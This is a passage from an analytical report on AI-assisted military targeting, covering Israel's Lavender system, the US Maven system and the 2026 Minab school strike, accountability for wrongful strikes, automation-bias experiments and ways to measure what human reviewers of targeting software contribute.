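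The figure of 3,700 is also not an estimate of how many people the army killed by mistake, because the 37,000 were potential targets and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. According to Ben Daniel, the army said it had hit 15,000 targets of all kinds by November 10, 2023, so it had probably not bombed a house for each name by then. The officers also disagreed about how long the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted. One said it took place only in the first week or two. But the army reportedly began relying on Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another officer said everyone on them went into the tracking software a few weeks later.

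The 20-second figure has the weakest sourcing, because it comes from one officer describing their own routine. It excludes the separate check on expected civilian harm, and the length of a review is a weak measure of its quality. The error rate excludes civilians who died next to a correctly identified militant. With a limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths per target, those civilians could greatly outnumber the people Lavender marked by mistake.

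### What has come out since

Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In August 2025, Abraham and Guardian journalist Emma Graham-Harrison reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database. According to Common Dreams, Israel believed it had killed about 8,900 militants by May of that year, which implied that at least 83 percent of the Palestinian dead were civilians.

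The count of militants comes from the military itself, so this is stronger evidence than an anonymous interview. But the percentage includes as civilians everyone whom Israeli intelligence had not recorded as militants, and it covers every kind of attack. It is consistent with the testimony about high limits on civilian deaths, but it provides little evidence about how often Lavender was wrong because it doesn't show whom each strike was meant to kill.

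More testimony followed in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military shorthand for collateral damage. The directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), write in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. The National (2026) quoted one witness as saying that "Twenty Naza became a benchmark". That figure matches the higher of the two limits in the 2024 investigation, but both accounts may come from the same person, because the directors had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles.

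The IDF categorically rejected the allegations the next day and said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. Three days later, its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, ordered a legal review of the film and an investigation into whether someone had leaked classified material for it (Ben Kimon, 2026, *‘Blood libel’*). These positions are in some tension, because people who never served would have had little classified material to leak, although investigating a possible leak doesn't concede that one took place.

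The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* raises a fair objection to the film. Estimating civilian deaths before a strike does not show that an army wants them, since commanders cannot reduce harm they have not estimated. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, gave the example of attacking a building from a different direction so that the blast faces open ground. The article concludes that the important dispute is over how high the limits were, how reliable the estimates were and what happened when an estimate approached the limit.

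Outside lawyers and officials have not settled that dispute. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak on the German site netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis which found that Lavender violates the law of war. Any such finding depends on which account of Lavender's use is true. A UN commission has described Israel's campaign as genocide, but that finding concerns the war as a whole. In August 2026 the Israeli military announced its first criminal investigations into its troops' conduct in Gaza, which concern the killing of a five-year-old girl and her family and of 15 paramedics (Frankel and Magdy, 2026, *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab*). No court or official inquiry appears to have published findings on how officers reviewed Lavender's names.

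### Who holds the evidence

Documents could resolve most of the disagreement.

| Question | The officers' account | The IDF's account | Evidence that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does Lavender do? | Rates people by how likely they are to be militants | Cross-references intelligence in a database | The software, its training data and its output |
| How did people check junior suspects? | They confirmed that the target was a man | Analysts examined each target independently | Logs of the files analysts opened and the names they rejected |
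| How did the army limit civilian deaths? | One number for all junior suspects | An individual assessment for each target | Written orders and the assessment for each strike |
| Was the target there? | Sometimes not, because nobody checked in time | No specific answer | Tracking data and assessments made after the strike |

The number of names that analysts rejected would be especially useful. If the staff who checked the sample found that one name in ten was wrong, analysts who examined later names independently should have rejected a similar share. If the analysts rejected almost none, the officers' account would be much more credible.

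The Israeli military holds any records of this kind, and the public does not know whether it kept logs detailed enough to answer the second question. Survivors can testify about who was in a house, but not about why the army chose it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports unless the IDF gives full access to its systems. Much of this material would reveal intelligence methods, so the army has a real reason not to publish it, but that reason is weaker when the material would be shown only to a judge or inspector with a security clearance.

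### Whether a 20-second check was a breach

If B.'s account is accurate, officers who checked only that a target was a man broke the directives as the IDF describes them, because that check did not address whether he was a militant. Spending ten minutes on it would have made no difference. The breach would be clear because, by the IDF's account, the directives specify what an analyst has to verify.

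A standard of "appropriate" or "context-appropriate" judgment has no such requirement. The army could argue that the judgment took place earlier, when staff tested the sample and commanders decided that 90 percent was good enough. The pilot in Ekelhof's example also relied on other people's vetting, but those people had vetted the particular compound the pilot bombed. The staff who tested Lavender had vetted a method and had not examined the people on its list outside the sample.

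Critics have a better argument under the duty to take feasible precautions, because the army knew that about one name in ten was wrong and used a check that could not catch the most common mistake. A court would still have to decide how much more checking was feasible in those weeks, and the law sets no minimum review time.

Ben Daniel argues that examining strikes one at a time also misses their scale. A commander might defend a single attack by saying the target was 90 percent likely to be a militant, but whoever approved the whole list could expect it to include thousands of people who were not militants. If the officers are right about the timing, someone approved the list about two weeks into the war. The first documents to request would be that order and the results of the sample.

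## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

The Israeli army denies using software to predict who is a militant. The Pentagon has been much more open about its targeting software, the Maven Smart System, and has praised its performance in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. That day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nobody has publicly established whether Maven played any part in choosing the school.

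### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 with the narrow task of flagging objects of interest in drone video. Analysts were spending sixteen-hour days watching the video for small signs of a threat, so engineers trained image-recognition models to show them where to look. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in a *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the models helped less than the engineers had hoped, because analysts still had to switch between eight disconnected screens and assemble the results in PowerPoint.

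The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, puts this work into a single program. It draws on intercepted signals and commercial data, among other sources, and uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Staff can plan a strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In the six-step sequence that Western militaries use, Maven mostly speeds up the steps before the engagement.

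The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It is unclear from that figure whether the model found new targets or sorted ones that planners already had. The Pentagon says that Maven neither selects nor removes targets on its own and that human commanders decide on every strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg reporting. Maven also can't correct outdated entries in the military's main intelligence databases.

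### Pace and staffing

American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets by March 11, according to WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says*. That is about 460 a day. By mid-May, Stanley put the total at "upwards of 13,000" and credited Maven and a related data platform with making it possible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the war's headquarters, Central Command, told senators that his forces had achieved their objectives in less than 40 days (Department of War's *Centcom Commander Says Epic Fury Crippled Iran*).

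In March, Cooper said AI tools could cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but did not name the tools, according to DefenseScoop. Stanley wrote that targeting timelines had fallen "from days into seconds", but also that synchronising targeting in the region had gone from weeks to hours. Stanley's two figures could both be true, since a search may take seconds while the staffs who must agree on a strike take hours. None of these figures shows how long anyone spent checking a target.

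The staffing figures are even less informative. Maven has more than 50,000 users, four times as many as before, and Stanley wants to extend it to over three million. But a user could be an intelligence analyst, a logistics officer or the president. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published how many people vetted targets during the war, so outsiders can't calculate how many targets each person handled in a day.

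### The school in Minab

AP (2026) used video, satellite images, human rights reports and interviews to reconstruct the morning of Saturday, February 28, a school day in Iran. Staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school began calling parents to collect their children after news of the bombing of Tehran arrived at about 9:40. State media announced at 10:15 that schools were closed nationwide. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. He heard the explosions ten minutes after leaving.

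The munitions struck at least five buildings in a walled compound that also held a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. How many hit the school is still unknown.

Counts of the dead vary. Doctors estimated that the local hospital had at least 108 bodies by that evening and warned that this was probably too low. According to AP, Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths, but CNN gives the state media count as 168 children and 14 adults. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites a total of 156 from the prosecutor in Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168. The Airwars count is probably the best because it is based on identified people, but its researchers had to work from open sources because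 Iran had shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out.

### Why the building was still a target

The school building had once belonged to the base. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, Air Force Times reported. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says recent satellite images clearly showed a school, with painted walls, play areas and sports fields.

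But American target data still described the old base. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to people briefed on the preliminary investigation who spoke to The New York Times (2026). Later reporting described several earlier chances to catch the mistake:

- One analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the war, a US official told AP, but the finding never reached the people who developed targets. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, attributes this partly to systems that did not exchange data.
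- The Pentagon keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said staff knew the list was out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the office, which stopped its work on updating the list.
- The Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to sources quoted by Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July.

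These accounts come mostly from anonymous officials, and the full investigation could contradict them. If they are right, longer deliberation would not have helped much by itself, because reviewers who compared the target with the outdated file would still have found that everything matched. They needed another source, such as a recent photograph, and the alerts were the only part of the process that prompted them to get one.

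Haste is easier to defend when a target can move, because a commander may have to rely on existing information if a missile launcher will drive away in ten minutes. The building in Minab had been there for more than a decade, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. There may have been a military reason to hit the rest of the base in the first wave, but that doesn't explain why nobody updated the building's file beforehand.

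Central Command has since tightened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. The Yeshiva World reports that it has also made dozens of changes to the software with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. These changes address the right problem, but the July reporting describes commanders who went ahead despite warnings. Better warnings will help only if someone has to resolve them before the strike, or at least record why they didn't.

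### What is known about the role of AI

On March 12, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon does not appear to have answered publicly.

The evidence fits at least three explanations. Maven might have recommended the building based on old data. It might only have carried an existing database entry into the strike plan. Or officers might have prepared this target without AI. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, but they spoke in March, before much of the reporting came out. The account of officers creating coordinates from old data fits all three explanations, because officers could have done that inside or outside Maven. The later changes to Maven don't prove that it contributed to the mistake, since engineers can add a check to software that played no part in one.

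AI might also have contributed indirectly. If software lets planners prepare many more targets, commanders may come to expect more targets and have less patience for checks. But commanders in a hurry ignored warnings long before AI existed, and nobody has shown that Maven caused the rush in this case.

The Pentagon may not always be able to tell whether a strike involved AI. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. If the same is true of Minab, even a complete and honest investigation might not answer the lawmakers' question.

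### The September hearing

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, none of whom represented the armed forces: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch and Joe Chapa, a research fellow at an applied ethics centre.

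The witnesses warned that human approval may not guarantee control over decisions made with AI, because targeting may move faster than people can confirm that a target is what the software or the database indicates (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Cooper has given the military's answers elsewhere, saying in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and telling reporters in April that "humans are always in the loop" (The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*). The military and the witnesses both accept that a person approves each strike, but they differ over how much that approval proves. Cooper's statements would be true even of the strike on the school if a person approved it.

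However, the speed the witnesses described doesn't necessarily prevent analysts from checking every target. If checking a building against recent images takes an analyst 20 minutes, 13 analysts on 12-hour shifts could check 460 targets a day. If each check took two hours, fewer than 80 analysts could do it. The first day was busier than average, and skilled analysts are scarce, but a military with 50,000 Maven users could probably find 80. Targeting moves faster than authentication when commanders add software without adding checkers, or when they let a strike go ahead before the check is done. Congress could ask about both of these decisions on staffing and procedure.

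Human Rights Watch had gone further in June, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states agree on rules (Human Rights Watch). That would cover much of what Maven does, but people would argue over the word "basis", since it isn't clear whether AI is the basis of a decision if it only moves a target from fortieth to third on a list. A broad moratorium might also discourage armies from using software to find outdated entries, a check that could have saved the school.

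*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions that legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. The most useful answers would be numbers, such as how many targets had unresolved alerts when commanders approved them.

### When software recommends and a person approves

Most proposed rules for autonomous weapons would not apply to Maven, because it is a decision-support system. Both the UN expert group's definition and Directive 3000.09 largely exclude such software.

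The missile doesn't bring the strike under those rules either, because a Tomahawk sent to coordinates that officers chose beforehand is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. If a person approved the target, even a treaty banning every autonomous weapon would not have prohibited the Minab strike.

This difference in treatment is partly reasonable, because a person can still reject a recommendation. But when the software and the reviewer rely on the same outdated record, the reviewer's check only repeats the software's. Similarly, the Patriot batteries near Karbala may have confirmed a false track using the same interference that produced it.

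The gap also gives developers an incentive to add a human approval step to avoid review. Suppose a company builds a system that finds targets and sends drones to attack them. The system might need senior review as an autonomous weapon. If the company adds a button that an operator must press before each attack, the system could fall into a category with fewer checks, even if operators give each decision little attention.

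SIPRI finds that both kinds of system affect people's role in targeting decisions, which is a reason to regulate them together. Identical rules for both would cover too much, as the CSIS proposal for Directive 3000.09 does. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates specific targets. One of the 2026 House proposals deals directly with decision-support systems.

The law of war applies with or without such a rule. Attackers must verify targets as far as is feasible, including targets suggested by a language model. Legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also cover new "means or methods" of warfare, which arguably include targeting software. The main gap is the lack of a preventive duty to test the software with its real users and data before a war, and to keep evidence of how those users checked its recommendations.

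### Routes to accountability

After a wrongful strike, there are four main ways to hold someone responsible, and each requires different information about the human decision.

| Route | What someone must establish | What they need to know about the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Internal investigation | How the mistake happened | What each reviewer saw, which warnings they bypassed and who allowed it |
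| Discipline | That a person neglected a duty | Which check that person had to make, and whether they made it |
| Criminal prosecution | Intent, or under some rules recklessness | What the person believed about the target and which risks they knowingly took |
| State responsibility | That the state breached an obligation | What information its forces had and which further checks were feasible |

In March, the United States opened a formal inquiry into the missile strike on an Iranian school, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. Investigators were to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it for further review.

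In July, Cohen reported that the Pentagon had also not ordered the last stage of its usual damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency examines all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage, and that the delay reflected failures going back years. An independent inquiry made sense because the agency had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. But the sources also said Central Command had restricted the interview material to a few officers, so commanders who were still launching strikes could not learn from it.

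Public acknowledgment has been slow too. Cooper testified in May that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us," then conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the Minab findings until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them by early December. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

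American military law punishes even negligent dereliction of duty, so a commander could discipline an officer who meant no harm. But the commander would have to identify the duty the officer neglected. If written procedure required someone to re-verify any target whose file was older than a set number of years, an officer who skipped that step broke a rule. If the alerts were only advice that senior commanders could override, the officer may have done nothing punishable, and attention should move to whoever authorised the override. A requirement to exercise "appropriate" judgment would not settle whether the officer had neglected a duty.

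The crime of intentionally attacking civilians requires the attacker to mean to hit civilians. An officer who sincerely believed the school was a naval building did not have that intent, even if the belief was careless. Some international judgments have accepted recklessness, meaning knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but ordinary negligence is not enough.

In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers the strike on the school and another the same day in the city of Lamerd, for which Central Command denies responsibility. The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). That rules out a stray missile,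 but it doesn't show that whoever chose the coordinates knew they were those of a school. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the report is not binding.

The alerts could be the most important evidence in a prosecution. If a commander read a warning about the Minab building and approved the strike anyway, a prosecutor could argue that the commander knew the risk. If someone switched off or overrode the alerts for hundreds of targets at once, that person may never have looked at Minab. But if the override covered 500 targets with outdated files, and one in every hundred of those files described a place that had since become civilian, whoever ordered it could expect about five wrongful strikes without knowing where they would occur. Criminal law is poorly suited to such cases because liability usually depends on what a person knew about a particular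 attack.

Finding a court would be hard as well. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and an American court-martial would depend on the same military that holds the report.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual is proven to have committed a crime. The question for Minab would be whether the United States took all feasible precautions. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) says the United States "clearly did not", and that the attack cannot be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

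The analyst's note matters more here than in a criminal case. A commander who never saw it can truthfully deny knowing about the school, but the United States would find that harder to argue, because one of its analysts had identified the school years earlier and its staff had failed to pass the finding on. Its best defence would be that the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them during planning, and that no military can connect every note in its archives. But the school's website and the satellite images were publicly available.

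The UN mission called for full reparations. It had asked the United States for information and meetings in June and received no reply, AP reported. Iran can't easily sue for reparations, because the International Court of Justice needs both countries' consent to hear a case. The two governments settled a similar dispute in 1996. The United States agreed to compensate the families of Iranians who died when an American warship shot down an airliner in 1988, without accepting legal liability. A similar payment over Minab would help families there, but it would not require anyone to disclose who bypassed the alerts.

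## Measuring what a human reviewer contributes

Admiral Cooper's assurance that humans make every final decision would be more convincing if the Pentagon could show how often those humans catch wrong recommendations. Researchers have measured something close to this in experiments, mostly on civilians and cadets. Armed forces could also measure it among their own staff, but the easiest figures to collect are how many recommendations people approve and how long they take, which are poor evidence that a review helps.

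### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by a few features, practised five times with feedback, and then identified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, a teammate recommended an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether they described the teammate as an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

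How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The rate was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience, peaked at 25 percent among those in the middle, and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

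Changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these percentages alone don't measure automation bias. Many participants also had good reason to want help. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, when guessing would have given 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice. People who got all five right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for people who got none right.

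*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that military cadets did Horowitz and Kahn's task differently from civilians. Horowitz and Kahn had defended testing civilians on the grounds that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of work, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. The follow-up gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could confirm the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 percent), and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). Those totals include trials in which the advice was right. For wrong advice alone, after adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates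 are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

The cadets clearly did better, but it is hard to say why. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but in their analysis a person's background in AI did not predict resistance to wrong advice. The cadets were also volunteers from a single American academy and took the test three years after the civilians, who came from nine countries. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, correctly identifying 77 percent in practice against the civilians' 52 percent, though the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

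The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and concludes that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. The trial counts cast doubt on that figure. The cadets completed 1,180 of the easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 of those rounds should have included advice. The paper's total of 516 is close to that, so it seems to cover all the rounds with advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

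A useful measure of a human reviewer has to count how often the reviewer rejects good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice, because either mistake can be deadly. When the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the crew had overridden a combat system that correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in a simulated drone mission, which they ran with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. They then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of the images, and a robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer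 in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online. A plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a talking humanoid.

The two tasks differ too much to compare the figures directly. But the West Point cadets could check the advice against a picture, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory, and people probably defer more when they have nothing to check. An analyst who had only the outdated file on the building in Minab would have been in a similar position. Holbrook and colleagues say their task doesn't resemble real military procedure, so it can't show how often a trained crew would defer. But it suggests that warning people about a machine's limits isn't enough to prevent deference, because the robot had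 told participants that it could be wrong.

Longer experience with a machine may not prevent this influence either. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets spent three months in a simulated command centre with an adviser, which was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. They then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 changed their answers, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

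This dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the changes aren't errors. No group answered again without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers only because the researchers asked them twice. Still, the study covers a judgment that the aircraft task leaves out. Besides identifying the target, a commander has to weigh expected deaths, and an adviser's recommendation may shift that judgment even when everyone agrees on the facts.

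The engineer Mary Cummings ran an experiment with a task closer to real operations, supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by Noel Sharkey, reports that operators whose role was to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, attributes this to quick, automatic thinking, as opposed to slower deliberation. People thinking quickly favour the answer they are given and ignore missing evidence, so they may mistake rakes on a truck for rifles. Sharkey's conclusion that approving a computer's choice is an unacceptable form of control goes too far, because the West Point cadets rejected most of the bad advice they received.

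In all of the experiments on aircraft, drones and moral dilemmas, however, people gave their own answer before they received any advice, whereas a reviewer of a target list usually sees the machine's answer first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they see a recommendation could reduce overtrust. If it does, these experiments may understate the bias in ordinary targeting work.

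The planted errors were also unusually common, since the AI advice was wrong about half the time. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines of varying accuracy. A targeting system that is right 99 times in 100 could therefore cause more automation bias than the experimental one did. But a trained crew may have better information, more time and colleagues to consult. The experiments show that training and the chance to check probably matter, but an army can't apply their percentages to its own analysts.

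### Approval rates and review time

An army could start evaluating its reviewers by counting how many recommendations they approve. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 80 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 18 of the right ones. Another reviewer pays no attention and rejects 98 at random. Both approve 902 recommendations, so the count doesn't distinguish the careful reviewer from the inattentive one.

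| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 80 | About 10 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 18 | About 88 |
| Approval rate | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 20 | About 90 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 2.2% | About 10% |

The two reviewers have the same approval rate, but the careful reviewer lets through less than a quarter as many errors. The random reviewer does not improve accuracy, since one in ten recommendations was wrong before the review and one in ten approved targets is wrong after it. This reviewer prevents only the errors that the army would avoid by sparing 98 targets at random.

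An approval rate is therefore useful mainly at the extremes, such as when a reviewer approves everything. An army could not defend its reviewers by showing that they reject about as many recommendations as the software gets wrong. A commander who set a target for rejections would make the rate even less useful, because reviewers could meet the target without reading the recommendations.

Review time has a similar weakness, because a long review doesn't show that anyone did the work. The random reviewer could spend ten minutes on each file before rejecting one at random, and a slow computer or an interruption would lengthen the average further. Short times are more informative, because nobody can read a twenty-page file in 20 seconds, the time one officer reported spending on each of Lavender's names. (Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such brief reviews were probably mistaken.)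 To judge whether a review was too short, an investigator also has to know what the check involved, since an experienced analyst may need only a few seconds to see that a photograph shows a playground.

### Seeded errors

To tell the two reviewers apart, an examiner needs recommendations whose correct answer is already known. The examiner can insert a recommendation known to be wrong, called a seeded error, and see whether the reviewer catches it. Airport security uses software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags, then shows the screeners whether they spotted them.

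If the examiner seeds ten errors, the careful reviewer should catch about eight and the random one about one. A pass mark of five would give the wrong result for either reviewer less than 1 percent of the time. Reviewers of similar ability are harder to tell apart. The examiner would need about 300 seeded errors per reviewer to distinguish reliably between someone who catches 80 percent of errors and someone who catches 70 percent. The test must also include recommendations known to be right, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every seeded error.

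The seeds have to resemble the mistakes the software makes. If an examiner had seeded Lavender's lists with women, officers who checked only a suspect's sex would have passed the test and still missed the system's most common mistake. The best seeds would probably be files from past cases in which someone later discovered the truth, shown as they stood at the time. That method misses mistakes nobody has discovered, which may be the hardest to catch.

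A missed seed doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer was careless. The Patriot crews of 2003 lacked information they needed to recognise a friendly aircraft, and a test on the same equipment might have exposed that problem before the war. If nine out of ten analysts miss the same seed, the army should check their data and tools before disciplining anyone. Kahn and colleagues add that written procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An analyst who follows such a procedure isn't showing automation bias, although the result for the people at the target is the same.

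Seeding a live operation with false targets raises a much more serious problem, because a reviewer might approve one and someone might attack it. The examiner would need a reliable way to remove each seed before it reached a weapon, and a single failure could kill people. The seed would also have to stay out of shared intelligence databases, where another analyst might later mistake it for a real target. In missile defence, a false track could make a crew fire into crowded airspace. A crew that knew about the practice might instead hold fire against a real missile, thinking it was a test.

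Testing reviewers on recorded missions avoids these dangers. A unit could replay last month's recommendations with seeds among them, on the same screens and at the same pace, with no link to any weapon. But people usually concentrate harder when they know someone is testing them, so the results may overstate how well they normally perform. Unannounced tests reduce this effect but require the unit to deceive its own soldiers. A soldier who approves a seeded school also has to live with knowing that a real attack would have killed the children. An army could reasonably ask its reviewers to consent in advance to occasional tests, without telling them when the tests will happen.

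Seeding errors can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. If real errors occur once in 1,000 cases and the examiner plants an error in one of every 20, reviewers may become more alert because they find errors more often. That could be a good reason to seed permanently, as airports do. But a unit that seeded heavily for one week and then stopped would learn little about how its staff work the rest of the year.

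### What flexibility costs

All of these measures need more data when the required level of human involvement depends on circumstances. If a military sorts each of the four variables (operating environment, target type, system capability and civilian risk) into three levels, there are 81 combinations, and each could require a different kind of review.

If 1,000 cases are spread evenly, each combination gets about 12. If a tenth of the recommendations are wrong, each combination has about one error, and a reviewer can only score 0 or 100 percent on a single error. By chance, about 22 of the 81 combinations would contain no errors. To get an average of ten errors in each, the military would need 8,100 cases.

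Real cases would be even less helpful, because they aren't spread evenly across combinations of conditions. A navy may track thousands of aircraft over the open sea before it faces one missile attack beneath an airline route. The rare combinations tend to be those where commanders most need to know how their crews will perform.

A uniform rule counts all 1,000 cases and all 100 errors towards one figure. This looks much easier to check, but the figure could hide a reviewer who catches nearly every error in the desert and almost none in a city. Flexible standards don't create all of the 81 combinations, because situations differ whatever the law says. They do add a separate requirement for each combination, so an inspector has to find out both how the reviewer performed in a city and what level of performance was "appropriate" there.

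Statisticians could estimate nine numbers instead of 81 by assuming that each variable has the same effect whatever the others are. But in the hard cases, the variables often interact. A shortage of time may do little harm over an empty ocean but a great deal under an airline route, and the simplified model would average the two effects.

A better solution is for the government to define a few common situations in advance and set a requirement for each. With six situations, 1,000 evenly spread cases would give about 167 in each, including about 17 errors, and 60 seeds would add ten more to each. This gives up some flexibility, because a commander would sometimes face a case that fits none of the six. But the commander could still depart from the requirement for the nearest situation and record why, and an inspector could compare the decision with that requirement.

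### A score for human control of cyber weapons

Another approach is to reduce human control to a single number. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) proposed such a score for cyber weapons that choose their own targets and actions after a state launches them. The score is a weighted average of five dimensions, each rated from 0 to 1. The paper calls the weights illustrative.

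| Dimension | Weight | What scores 0 | What scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.25 | No documented study of the system's behaviour before use | Documented behaviour across the conditions of its use |
| Prediction | 0.25 | The state can't see how the system will choose targets | The state can list the targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | No way to abort | A designated operator can abort at any time |
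| Time | 0.10 | An action is irreversible as soon as the state can observe it | Hours or more to step in |
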